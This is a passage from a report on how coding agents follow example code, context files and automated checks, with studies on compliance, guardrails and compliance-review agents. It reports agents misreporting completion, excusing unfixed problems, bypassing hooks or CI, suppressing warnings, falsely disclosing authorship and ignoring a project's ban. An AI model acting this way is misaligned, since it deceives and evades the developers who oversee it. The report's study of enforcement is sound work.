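GPT-6 Sol followed the snippet every time, while Sonnet followed it in 8 of 30 trials. The written rule said that it took precedence over existing code, but the snippet carried no such statement, so the result does not prove that prose works better than code. Without that statement, the snippet could be read as an instruction or as one more example. Adding a sentence like "Handle keys and retries the way this function does" removes some of the ambiguity, and the results with both the snippet and the written rule suggest that explicitly stating which code takes priority resolves what remains.

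The researchers compared snippets with rules only in the small service they had built. In four open-source repositories, they tested existing code and a written rule, and both had strong effects there too. The trials measured only which of two correct styles the agent chose, so they don't show how often a snippet would stop an agent from writing a fault like the one in the refund loop.

### When examples do harm

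Agents copy incidental details along with the intended pattern. Zhu and colleagues asked for code that turns a priority number into a label. Without relevant code to imitate, the agents used a lookup table in 59 of 60 trials. When the existing code used a chain of `if` and `elif` conditions, they used a chain in all 60. A previous developer may have had a good reason for the chain or may just have typed it first, and the code doesn't show which. An agent could likewise copy the five-second timeout from `charge_card` into the refund function, even if the payment company takes longer to process refunds.

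Copying also keeps outdated code in use. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, studied deprecated functions, which still work but are discouraged by their makers, who plan to remove them. They cut off 28,125 real Python functions just before a library call and had seven models continue them. Some of the original functions used a deprecated call and others used its replacement. The rate at which the models chose the deprecated call differed significantly between the two groups, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the surrounding code. Those models are old now, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that nearby code still influences what current agents write.

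A snippet in a context file can become outdated too, because nobody has to update it when the real code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that agents followed outdated written rules over the current code in 90% of their choices. The study did not test snippets, which may influence agents less. Giving the agent the name of a function in the repository would be safer than pasting in a copy, since the agent would then read the current version.

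Every copy also becomes an example for the next change. Once the shop merges the faulty refund loop, an agent that later adds partial cancellations will find one correct and one faulty retry loop in the payment code. The faulty one is in the refund code, which is probably closer to the new feature.

Even correct examples can lower accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the usefulness of an example as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so a harmful example has a negative value. In one experiment, models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative after reading 32 labelled examples. Replacing all 32 ordinary examples with correctly labelled negated sentences, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, from 98% to 66%. Replacing examples with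 irrelevant facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", did much less damage. The negated reviews probably did more harm because they belonged to the right task but represented an unusual part of it, and the model applied what they had in common to ordinary reviews.

This hardly affected the largest recent models, so the danger is probably small for the models behind today's leading coding agents, although Qiu and colleagues tested reviews, logic puzzles and arithmetic, not programming. Teams that run small models on their own machines have more reason to check that a snippet represents the usual case.

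### Whether uniform code is easier to skim

Snippets might also help the reviewer. If all of a team's code follows the same few patterns, a reader could skim the familiar parts and concentrate on what differs. This is plausible, but the experiments on examples do not test it, because none of them asked a person to read the code. Bohr counted tokens and functions, Zhu and colleagues classified styles and ran tests, and Gao and colleagues compared outputs with reference answers. Bohr explicitly leaves open whether developers would find the shorter programs easier to understand and change.

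Some indirect evidence supports steering the assistant with example snippets. Reviewers accept incorrect revisions more often when the code is complex, so patterns that keep code simple could help them. Shorter code also takes less time to read. But the shortest programs in Bohr's experiment had lost most of their docstrings, which some readers rely on. A program can also be short or simple without resembling the code around it.

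Uniformity could even make faults harder to see. Suppose every payment function in the shop creates its key on the line above the loop, except the refund function, which creates it one line lower. A reviewer who has read twenty of these functions might notice the difference at once, or might recognise the familiar timeout, waits and key and scroll on. To find out which happens more often, researchers could plant the same faults in uniform and varied versions of a program and count how many faults reviewers find in each version in a fixed time.

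## Written rules for coding agents and how often they are followed

In the trials by Zhu and colleagues, agents had only one written rule to follow, and they almost always followed it. Agents follow the rules in a real context file less reliably, because it contains many rules, some of them vague or out of date.

### What a context file contains and when an agent loads it

A context file has no required format. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short example that lists the commands for installing and testing a project. The example then gives style rules, such as which import syntax to use, and asks the agent to run single tests instead of the whole suite. Real files are usually longer. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of 638 words across hundreds of files. It also cites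 a survey of about 2,300 files, in which 70% covered implementation details and 62% gave build and run commands, but only 14.5% mentioned security.

Agents load the rules file when a session starts, and some combine several files. Codex starts with a personal file that applies to all of a developer's projects, then adds the files in the repository, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

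No step in this process compares the finished code with the rules, and the agent gets no error message when it breaks one. Anthropic describes Claude Code's file as "context, not enforced configuration". A developer who wants to block an action whatever the model decides needs a hook, which is a program that Claude Code runs before the action. Without a hook or some other check, the shop would learn of a broken rule only if somebody noticed it.

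### Which rules a program can check

The shop's context file might include these three rules:

```text
- Store money as whole cents, in variables ending in _cents.
- Run the linter before committing.
- Handle payment errors gracefully where appropriate.
```

A program can check much of the first rule by looking in the changed files at the names of variables that hold money. The second rule is just as clear, but when a linter (a program that looks for style problems and common mistakes) finds nothing to fix, the files may look the same whether or not the agent ran it, so a checker would need the log of the agent's session. Nobody can check the third rule until somebody decides what "gracefully" means and when it is appropriate.

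Voria and colleagues sorted rules in much the same way. They called a rule explicit if the file states it directly, actionable if it describes something concrete an agent can do, and observable if the changed files show whether the agent did it. The house rule on idempotency keys meets all three criteria, since a program can look for a key on every outgoing payment call, though the refund loop would also pass that check.

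### Measuring compliance in real commits

Voria and colleagues wanted to know how often agents follow the rules in real projects. They matched 621 versions of context files to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 public repositories. Each commit went with the version of the file in force when the agent made it. A small language model extracted the rules and classified them, and the researchers then tried to write a separate checking program for every observable rule. Most rules dropped out along the way:

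| Stage | Rules left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Explicit | 10,324 |
| Also actionable | 8,726 |
| Also observable | 6,552 |
| Converted into an accepted script | 4,123 |
| Relevant to at least one commit | 2,053 |

One of the researchers checked the model's work on 84 files and found that it had classified observability correctly 85% of the time. In most of the errors, it had labeled a rule observable when it wasn't, so the count of 6,552 is probably too high.

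To produce the scripts, the researchers gave another small model a description of what obeying the rule would look like in the files. The model wrote ten candidate scripts and, separately, ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the rule and the other breaking it. The researchers ran every script on every pair and accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of at least one other script. This produced scripts for 62.9% of the observable rules. The rate was 75.6% for configuration rules but only 48.5% for security rules, so the results cover a smaller share of the rules that may matter most.

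One of the researchers read 94 scripts that had passed this procedure and found that 67 (71.3%) did what the rule required. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a rule in a context file was to name test files after the module they test, as in `test_refund.py`, a script with this mistake might require a file with exactly that name.

The researchers then calculated, for each rule, the share of relevant commits that passed its script. The average was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. They followed the remaining 8.3% in some relevant commits but not others.

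The median rule had only three relevant commits, and 540 rules had just one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. Small samples only partly explain why so many rules were always or never followed. If agents followed every rule at random 60% of the time, about 9% of rules with five relevant commits would be followed always or never. The actual share was 86% among the 819 rules with at least five relevant commits.

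Faulty scripts are a more serious alternative explanation. A script that checks for the wrong file name will fail commit after commit, making it look as if agents never follow the rule. Since nearly three in ten accepted scripts were wrong, some of the 37.3% may reflect bad measurement. The scripts also check whole files instead of only the changed lines, so a violation that was already in a file can count against an agent that edits it.

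Other errors overstate how often agents comply. When a commit contained nothing relevant to a rule, 62.3% of the accepted scripts still reported that the agent had complied. Voria and colleagues tried to remove such cases by matching rules to commits by file type, but a rule about Python payment code would still count as relevant to any commit that touched a Python file. They could not estimate the combined effect of these errors, so 59.8% may be too high or too low.

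Differences between kinds of rules were mostly uncertain. The clearest difference was that agents followed rules about implementation details (63.6%) more often than rules about testing (49.2%). Copilot's rate (66.0%) was higher than Claude Code's (52.2%), but the two agents worked in different repositories under different rules, so the comparison is a poor basis for choosing between them.

The study also cannot show that the context file caused agents to comply, because an agent that would have used the right naming style anyway still counts as having followed the rule.

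### One rule in 1,650 sessions

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided this last problem by choosing a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The context file told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. With the rule, usually about two thirds of functions had the comment, compared with none of 1,669 without it.

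The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, mostly written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of context files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule by forbidding such comments. None of these had a detectable effect. Compliance was 60.0% with the shortest file and 64.0% with the longest, and 67.7% with the rule at the top of the file and 61.8% with it at the bottom. For length and contradiction, the results are evidence that there is no effect. For position and number of files, they only make an effect larger than about six percentage points unlikely.

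The task affected compliance much more. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page but only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that mainly involved changing existing code, so it is unclear whether such work generally lowers compliance or this task was unusual.

Compliance also fell as a session went on. The odds that a function had the comment (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of non-compliance) fell by 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, an agent that started at 80% compliance would be at about 63% fifteen functions later. The decline varied widely between tasks. On the analytics page, compliance in component files (the building blocks of a page) fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while a task that added user login showed no steady decline.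 McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test it, so a separate study is needed to confirm it.

If the decline is real, checking only the start of a long change is an unreliable way to tell whether an agent followed the rules. A reviewer of the 600-line refund change might see the house style in the first few functions and wrongly assume that the rest follows it too.

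The required comment was easy to understand and had no effect on what the program did. Newer models may also do better. Claude Opus 4.7 added the comment to 82.0% of functions with the same file, but it ran on a later version of Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference.

### When a rule conflicts with the task

A rule that changes how a program behaves can do harm even when an agent follows it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on small programs for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. Dhuri preregistered the test, publishing the hypotheses and analysis code before running it. Four coding agents worked through three-step tasks with the rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file, and hidden tests measured the result.

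The rules changed the results of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) by less than 2.5 percentage points. OpenAI's Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file and 100% with the neutral file, but 67.7% with the rules.

The cause was a conflict between two rules in the file, which Dhuri had not planned. The first was that agents must implement exactly what each task specified. The second was that any part of the program that handles repeatable requests, such as payment calls, must require an idempotency key from the caller. Codex applied the second rule broadly and made the program reject requests without a key, even where the task had not specified one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed. The other agents gave priority to the task.

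Codex's reading was defensible because the same file had a rule that agents should choose the strictest interpretation of an ambiguous requirement. Dhuri, who wrote both the file and the hidden tests, accepts that the text supports what Codex did. A different author might have written tests that the other three agents would have failed.

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Its own tests did pass, because it had written them with the same understanding of the rule that it used for the code. These 11 steps came from only four programs, and later steps inherited the problem from earlier ones, so the result shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

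Dhuri's test could hardly have shown a benefit from the rules file. Automatic checkers looked for the kinds of bugs the rules were meant to prevent, but all 31 of their warnings were false alarms, so they found no real bugs even in code written without the file. Dhuri also tested whether agents would take forbidden actions, but the agents tried to do so too rarely to show whether the rules made a difference.

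McMillan's contradictory instruction had no effect, while Dhuri's lowered one agent's score by a third. The results are compatible because McMillan counted only how often the agent obeyed one of the two instructions, and a comment cannot make a program fail. In Dhuri's test, each agent had to resolve the conflict in working code, and the hidden tests accepted only one answer.

The shop could also make its house rule more precise: "Create one idempotency key per refund and send the same key on every retry. This applies only to calls we make to the payment company." The first sentence rules out the faulty loop, and the second should prevent an agent from demanding keys everywhere else.

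### Rules that agents do not look up

McMillan and Dhuri put their rules in files that the agent loads automatically. Projects also keep rules in contribution guidelines and pull request templates, which a human newcomer might know to read. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied rules that open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. In its benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, four agents received 106 real issues to fix in 49 repositories. Some projects banned AI contributions, while others required contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks or leave a step to a person.

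When the rule was not in an automatically loaded file, agents opened the file that contained it in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). Yang and colleagues then tried copying the rule word for word into AGENTS.md. Separately, they let agents finish without help, and if an agent had broken a rule, they sent it one message naming that rule. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

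| Rule | No help | Rule copied into AGENTS.md | After a message naming the broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | not measured | 0–33% |

Copying the rule helped most agents with disclosure but hardly changed how often they ran the required checks. GPT-5.5 nearly always ran them and GPT-5.3-Codex almost never did, whether or not the rule was copied. The message worked much better, but it can only be sent after someone or something detects the violation. Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and a check that only looks for a disclosure would accept this.

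Bans were the least effective rules. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases, even after a message quoted the ban and asked it to withdraw. Yang and colleagues think agents readily add a step to their work but resist undoing work, perhaps because training never rewards them for stopping. Another possible explanation is that the user had asked for a fix, so the agent had to choose between the user's request and the project's policy. The study cannot separate these explanations, and newer models have since replaced those it tested. Either way, projects that are serious about a ban should follow the study's advice and enforce it outside the agent, for instance with a CI check that blocks the merge.

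Giving agents a longer list of rules also has a modest effect. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tested agents on repositories' contribution policies. In runs that produced working code, an average of 22.6 policies applied, and agents broke 7.7 of them. When agents were given the policies, they still broke 6.6.

### Outdated and badly written rules

The rules discussed so far were accurate for the project. Xu and Wu found that agents usually follow outdated rules too, so it matters how often context files are wrong.

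Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared files written for coding agents in 3,346 open-source projects with the code they describe. An estimated 2.2% of the 41,090 references to files and folders were wrong, a slightly lower rate than in the projects' README files, which are written for people. When moving code made a reference out of date, developers fixed the reference 61% of the time, usually in the same commit.

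Rules about how parts of a program may depend on each other, such as "the web pages must not import the database code", were less accurate. The researchers could check 184 of these rules. Existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Such rules often describe the design a team wants instead of the one it has. The rule then conflicts with the surrounding code, which an agent also tends to imitate.

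Ghimire and Damian also cite an earlier study that found that 23.0% of 356 repositories contained references to code that no longer existed. This is much higher than 2.2%, but a repository counts toward the 23.0% if it has even one such reference.

Other problems come from how people write the files. Dos Santos and colleagues looked for six common mistakes in the context files of 100 popular repositories. In 62% of the files, developers had repeated rules that a linter or similar tool already checks. Specialised instructions that most sessions do not need appeared in 35%, and 42% were too long, defined as over 200 lines. The six mistakes also include contradictory rules and agent-generated files that nobody revised.

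The researchers compiled this list from 14 articles and guides and did not test whether the mistakes make agents perform worse. McMillan's results give little support to the advice about length, at least for files of up to 500 lines and a simple rule. A long file still costs more to process and gives its maintainers more text to keep up to date.

### Whether following the rules produces better code

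Teams write context files partly in the hope that agents will complete more tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this with four agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They ran 138 tasks from repositories with developer-written context files under three conditions: no file, the developers' file and a file generated by the agent. They ran another 300 tasks, from well-known repositories without context files, with no file and with a generated one.

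The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while the generated files lowered it by 2% on the first set of tasks and 0.5% on the second. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%, because agents ran more tests and read more files. Repository overviews did not help agents find the right code sooner.

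*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) likewise found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, although the study could not exclude effects smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents mostly failed because they designed or connected the code badly, which knowledge of the repository would not have fixed. A context file can only make a visible difference on tasks at the border between success and failure, and Khatri found that these tasks differ between agents. Two studies with different agents may disagree for that reason alone.

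Studies also disagree about the effect on time and token use. Voria and colleagues cite a study in which agents finished 28.6% faster and used 16.6% fewer tokens in repositories with an AGENTS.md file, but Gloaguen and colleagues found the opposite. Differences in tasks and agents may explain this, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow context files well, while Voria and colleagues found that agents never follow more than a third of the rules. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on tool use. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. This is strong evidence that the file influenced the agents, but it does not give a compliance rate, since agents could have ignored `uv`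 in many tasks and still averaged 1.6 uses. Voria and colleagues measured a compliance rate but did not show whether the rules influenced the agents.

Ghimire and Damian found that only 0.29% of agent-assisted commits broke a dependency rule, compared with 0.16% of other commits. The counting method matters even more here, because they counted a violation only when the commit itself added a forbidden import, while Voria and colleagues checked the whole file as the commit left it, for many kinds of rules. Ghimire and Damian found only 14 violations in 7,480 commits, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

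Task success is a poor measure of whether an agent followed a project's rules. In one example from *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's change to the Python library Jinja passed 171 functional checks but lacked an entry in the changelog, the list of changes that the project requires contributors to update. Most tests don't check such requirements, so an agent gains nothing in these benchmarks by following them. In Dhuri's experiment, the agent that applied the idempotency rule most strictly got the lowest score.

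A team can therefore find out whether agents follow its own rules only by checking directly. OpenAI's *Customization* advises developers to write AGENTS.md first and then enforce its rules with linters and pre-commit hooks, which run before the agent can save a commit.

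## Turning written rules into automatic checks

A team can run linters and other deterministic checks on every change without waiting for a human reviewer, but each kind of check covers only part of what a written rule might require.

### What each kind of check finds and misses

| Check | What it reads | What it reports | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | The code and the types of its values | Text where the program needs a number | An amount in euros where the payment company expects cents |
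| Linter | The wording and structure of the code | Bad style and common mistakes | A tidy function that calculates the wrong refund |
| Static security analyser | The structure of the code and sometimes the path data takes through it | Known dangerous patterns, such as a database query that includes text typed by a user | A missing check that the customer owns the order |
| Dependency and licence check | The list of outside packages, with their versions and licences | Missing packages, known vulnerabilities and licences the company forbids | Code that the agent copied in without a package |
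| Architecture check | Which files import which others | An import that the team's design forbids | Two components that change the same stored data behind each other's backs |

Linters cover the widest range of rules. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (2026) lists rules that run from style to logic. Flake8 flags variables named `l`, `O` or `I` because they look like digits. Pylint flags `except Timeout or ConnectionError`, a bug that could easily turn up in a retry loop. The line appears to handle both errors, but Python handles only the first.

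Many rules in context files are better enforced by automatic tools. Dos Santos and colleagues give the example of Google's adk-python, whose AGENTS.md required agents to indent by two spaces and keep lines to 80 characters. A formatter, which rewrites the layout of code, can apply both rules every time without taking up space in the prompt.

The refund loop passes every check in the table. The key is text, as the type checker requires. The `uuid` module comes with Python, and the payment code is allowed to call the payment company.

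### Invented packages

Language models sometimes name packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on nearly 40,000 programming requests each. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in the answers were invented, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. 104 of the invented names appeared in the answers of all five models.

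An invented package name usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the agent or developer looks for another package. But an attacker can register the name and publish malware under it. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

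A check that only confirms that a package exists would therefore pass the most dangerous cases. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, recommends a check that blocks packages below a minimum age and treats those less than 30 days old as suspicious. It also recommends a list of approved packages, which is stricter but requires somebody to approve every addition.

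Even the simple check is easy to get wrong. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list because they were correct Python imports that differ from their package names. For example, code that uses the package PyYAML imports `yaml`. A check that treats import and package names as the same will block working code.

### Asking an agent to run a check and enforcing it

A check can run while the agent edits, when it commits, or in CI. Running it early leaves less code to redo, but early checks run on a machine where the agent may be able to skip them.

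*GenAI-based development platform* (Richardson, 2026) describes four guardrails for working with Claude Code. The first is a written checklist of tools the agent must run before each commit, including a linter and a type checker. Another tool on the list is CodeScene, which scores how easy code is to maintain, and every file the agent modifies must score a perfect 10. Claude Code often tried to justify leaving problems unfixed, for instance by calling them "pre-existing".

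Richardson therefore added a pre-commit hook, which runs the tests and most of the same tools and blocks the commit if any of them fails. The hook leaves out the tool that looks for unused code, because somebody has to interpret its output. The third guardrail repeats the tests and linting in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, in case the agent bypasses the hook. The fourth runs CodeScene on the pull request and can block the merge if the score is below 10. The CodeScene check now rarely fails, because the hook finds most problems first.

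This is one developer's account and includes no failure counts, but it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that some agents skip required checks even when AGENTS.md lists them.

The hook is harder to bypass than the checklist, but an agent with permission to run any command can use a Git option to skip it. CI runs on another machine, so its weak point is that an agent can edit the files that define its jobs. OWASP recommends requiring designated reviewers for changes to those files and to context files, and adding CI rules that flag deleted tests and unexpected changes outside the task.

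Checks can run frequently during editing. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran a security analyser whenever a model completed a line and the code so far was valid. When the analyser raised a warning, their software removed the flagged code, gave the model the warning and let it continue from there. This used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as writing without guidance, while methods that repeatedly revised the whole program used up to 24.1 times as many. However, with DeepSeek V4.1-flash, a quick model, one version of the method took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as writing without guidance.

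### ContextCov

Somebody has to write the checks for a team's own rules. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes software that produces them from the context file.

ContextCov first parses the file into a tree of headings and the text under them, because headings can limit where a rule applies. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then restates each rule so that it makes sense on its own.

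Next, the model assigns the rule to one of four types. Process rules concern the commands an agent may run, and source rules concern what the code looks like. The other two types are architecture rules that depend only on file locations and imports, and architecture rules that require judgement, such as a rule against using another component's stored data. The house rule on idempotency keys would probably count as a source rule.

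For every type except the last, the model writes a check in Python and saves it in a file that developers can read and correct. The checks then run without a model. For rules that require judgement, a language model does the check each time and can only issue a warning.

To enforce a process rule, ContextCov places a small program with the same name as a real command, such as `npm`, where the computer will find it before the real one. If the agent runs a forbidden `npm` command, this program blocks the command and prints the rule. The agent reads the message like any other error and can try something else. For a source rule, the check parses the changed code and reports the file and line of each violation.

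Sharma designed ContextCov to interpret unclear rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm" blocks three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Developers can fix a false alarm by making the rule more precise, but they may never learn of a violation that a lenient check missed.

In the first evaluation, ContextCov generated 46,316 checks from the context files of 723 repositories. Of the 34,374 that consisted of code, all but one had valid syntax, but this does not show that they checked the right thing. About a quarter of all the checks found violations in existing code. A team that immediately required every check to pass before merging might be unable to merge anything, so it would do better to start by checking only changed code, which ContextCov allows.

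A revised version of the study tested an agent running GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming tasks from 12 mainly Python repositories. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov, 67.0% with the rules only in the prompt, and 50.3% when a language model reviewed compliance.

These scores came from the same ContextCov checks that had earlier sent the agent error messages. The 21-point gain is good evidence that agents correct the problems a check reports, but weaker evidence that they followed the rules as maintainers meant them, especially since a model had written the context files for repositories that lacked one.

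The checks also made mistakes. In a sample of 384 reported violations, 82.8% were correct, as judged mainly by Claude Opus 4.5. An agent that acted on the other 17% would have changed code for no reason. Voria and colleagues had a similar problem with their generated scripts. A developer should therefore read a generated check before it is used to block changes, which is at least quicker than reading every change it will be applied to.

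### How many security faults static analysis finds

Static analysers examine code without running it. Lunghi and colleagues measured how well two of them, Semgrep and Bandit, identify insecure Python programs written by language models. They used three sets of tasks and counted only programs that worked. To determine which programs were insecure, they used security tests, real attacks or a separate model. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1-flash.

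| Task set | Working programs that were insecure | Insecure programs flagged (recall) | Flagged programs that were insecure (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed nearly all the insecure programs. On BaxBench, the programs they flagged were no more likely to be insecure than programs in general. Their recall was high on RiskyPy, partly because its tasks were chosen for having solutions that trigger warnings, but about half of the programs they flagged there were secure.

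A careful team should expect better results than these, because the researchers did not adapt the analysers' standard rules and left out slower tools that trace data through a whole program. Still, a change that passes such a scan may well be insecure, particularly if it lacks a necessary permission check or contains a logic error.

### Whether warnings improve the code

Returning warnings to the model can greatly reduce the issues a checker reports. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o warnings from Bandit and Pylint over up to ten rounds, and the share of programs with security issues fell from over 40% to 13%. But Bandit both supplied the security warnings and counted the remaining issues, so the drop may include programs where a change removed the warning but left the weakness in place.

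Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, repeated this kind of loop on current models and added measures that do not depend on the analysers. For a fairer comparison, Kadam also had the model make four separate attempts and used software to pick the one that passed the visible tests with the fewest warnings. Both methods used four model calls. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.5.

| | One attempt | Best of four attempts | Analyser feedback |
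|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a security issue, by analyser count | 42.7% | 31.2% | 13.8% |
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, by analyser count | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| Working and secure in CWEval's tests | 74.9% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Working and secure under BaxBench's attacks | 58.5% | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Readability score from a language model, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |

The analysers reported far fewer problems after feedback, but the independent security results barely differed from those of the best of four attempts. Across four models, feedback was clearly better in only one of 16 comparisons on independent measures. Readability scores were lower with feedback than for the best of four attempts on every model.

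Lunghi and colleagues found a similar gap on RiskyPy. They tested four methods that used analyser warnings on three models. All 12 combinations increased the share of working programs without warnings, but only two showed a significant gain in programs that worked and were actually secure.

Both gains came from DeepSeek V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models. When it received warnings as it wrote, the share of its programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. When it was asked to criticise and revise its own code without an analyser, the share was 63.5%, but at far greater cost. Fixes worked best when they were local, such as replacing an XML parser with a safer one. The two older Qwen models often broke the program when a fix required reorganising the surrounding code.

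A model may break working code by acting on false alarms that developers tend to ignore. In BaxBench, each task required a server to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep has a rule against that setting. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first, and this often made the server unreachable. A full coding agent might have noticed the problem when it tried to connect, but these models could not run their code. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out warnings that conflict with the task before a model receives them.

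An agent can also silence a warning openly. In Java, the comment `//NOSONAR` makes the analyser SonarQube ignore every warning on that line, and an annotation can switch off a rule for a whole class, including code added later. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is genuine, then fixes it or suppresses it, preferably on one line only. Suppression is reasonable for false alarms, but a gate that counts only remaining warnings will pass both fixes and suppressions. A simple extra check can flag every new suppression comment for a person to approve.

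### Rules about form and rules about meaning

A rule about form concerns what the code looks like, and a program can usually check it by reading the code. A rule about meaning concerns what happens when the code runs. The shop's house rule is written as a rule about form, since it requires only a key on every call, but its purpose is to stop customers from being refunded twice.

The shop could check the rule as written with the first half of this program, and add the second half after discovering the refund fault:

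```python
import ast

def check(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
            call = ast.unparse(node)
            if (call.startswith("provider.post(")
                    and "Idempotency-Key" not in call):
                yield node.lineno, "payment call without a key"
        elif isinstance(node, (ast.For, ast.While)):
            loop = ast.unparse(node)
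            if "provider.post(" in loop and "uuid4(" in loop:
                yield node.lineno, "new key inside a payment loop"
```

The first half passes the faulty refund loop because the call has a key. The second half flags it because the loop both creates a key and calls the payment company. It would miss the fault if the agent had moved the line that creates the key into a separate function called `new_key`. It would also flag a correct loop that refunds twenty different customers and creates one key for each. The program matches a text pattern that often accompanies the fault, so an agent told to clear the warning could do so by renaming a function.

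Sometimes a team can change the code so that a rule about form is enough. The shop could write a single function that handles keys and retries for all payment calls, have someone review it closely, and add an architecture check that blocks any other file from calling the payment company directly. An agent adding refunds would then not have to write its own retry loop and risk getting it wrong. The architecture check would still not catch the agent calling the shared function twice for one refund.

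## Compliance agents: a second model that checks changes against the rules

A compliance agent reads a change alongside the team's written rules and reports violations. Unlike the shop's pattern check for payment loops, it can, at least in principle, follow what the code does. Its reports can prompt the coding agent to fix its own work, as messages naming a broken rule often did in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

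### How a compliance agent reviews a change

A short published prompt called *guidelines-compliance* shows the basic design. The agent reads the main CLAUDE.md file, any CLAUDE.md files in folders with changed code, and the project's linter settings. It extracts every explicit rule and checks each changed line against it. For each violation, it has to quote the rule, show the code that breaks it and suggest a fix. It must not invent rules or apply general good practice, and if a rule is ambiguous, it must give the code the benefit of the doubt. If the project has no written rules, the agent stops.

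These restrictions reduce false alarms, but they also limit the agent to problems that the rules cover. The refund loop satisfies the shop's house rule as written, so an agent that follows this prompt should report nothing. If the shop adopts the more precise rule about retries, the agent can quote it next to the line that creates a new key inside the loop. It could do so even if a helper function created the key, a case the shop's pattern check would miss.

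Anthropic's review plugin for Claude Code combines this kind of audit with a search for bugs. Its page, *Code Review*, lists five reviewers that work in parallel. One checks compliance with CLAUDE.md, one looks for bugs, and the others examine the code's history, comments on earlier pull requests, and comments in the code. The plugin scores its confidence in each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score 80 or higher. The scores are a model's own estimates, so this threshold does not guarantee that 80% of the comments are right.

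skills.sh's *code-review* contains what appears to be the full prompt of another release, with four reviewers. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models.

| Step | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Haiku | Stop if the pull request is closed, a draft, trivial or already reviewed |
| Finding the rules | Haiku | List the CLAUDE.md files that apply to the changed files |
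| Summary | Sonnet | Summarise the change |
| Compliance | Two Sonnet agents | Compare the change with the rules, independently of each other |
| Bugs | Two Opus agents | Look for obvious bugs in the diff, and for security and logic problems in the new code |
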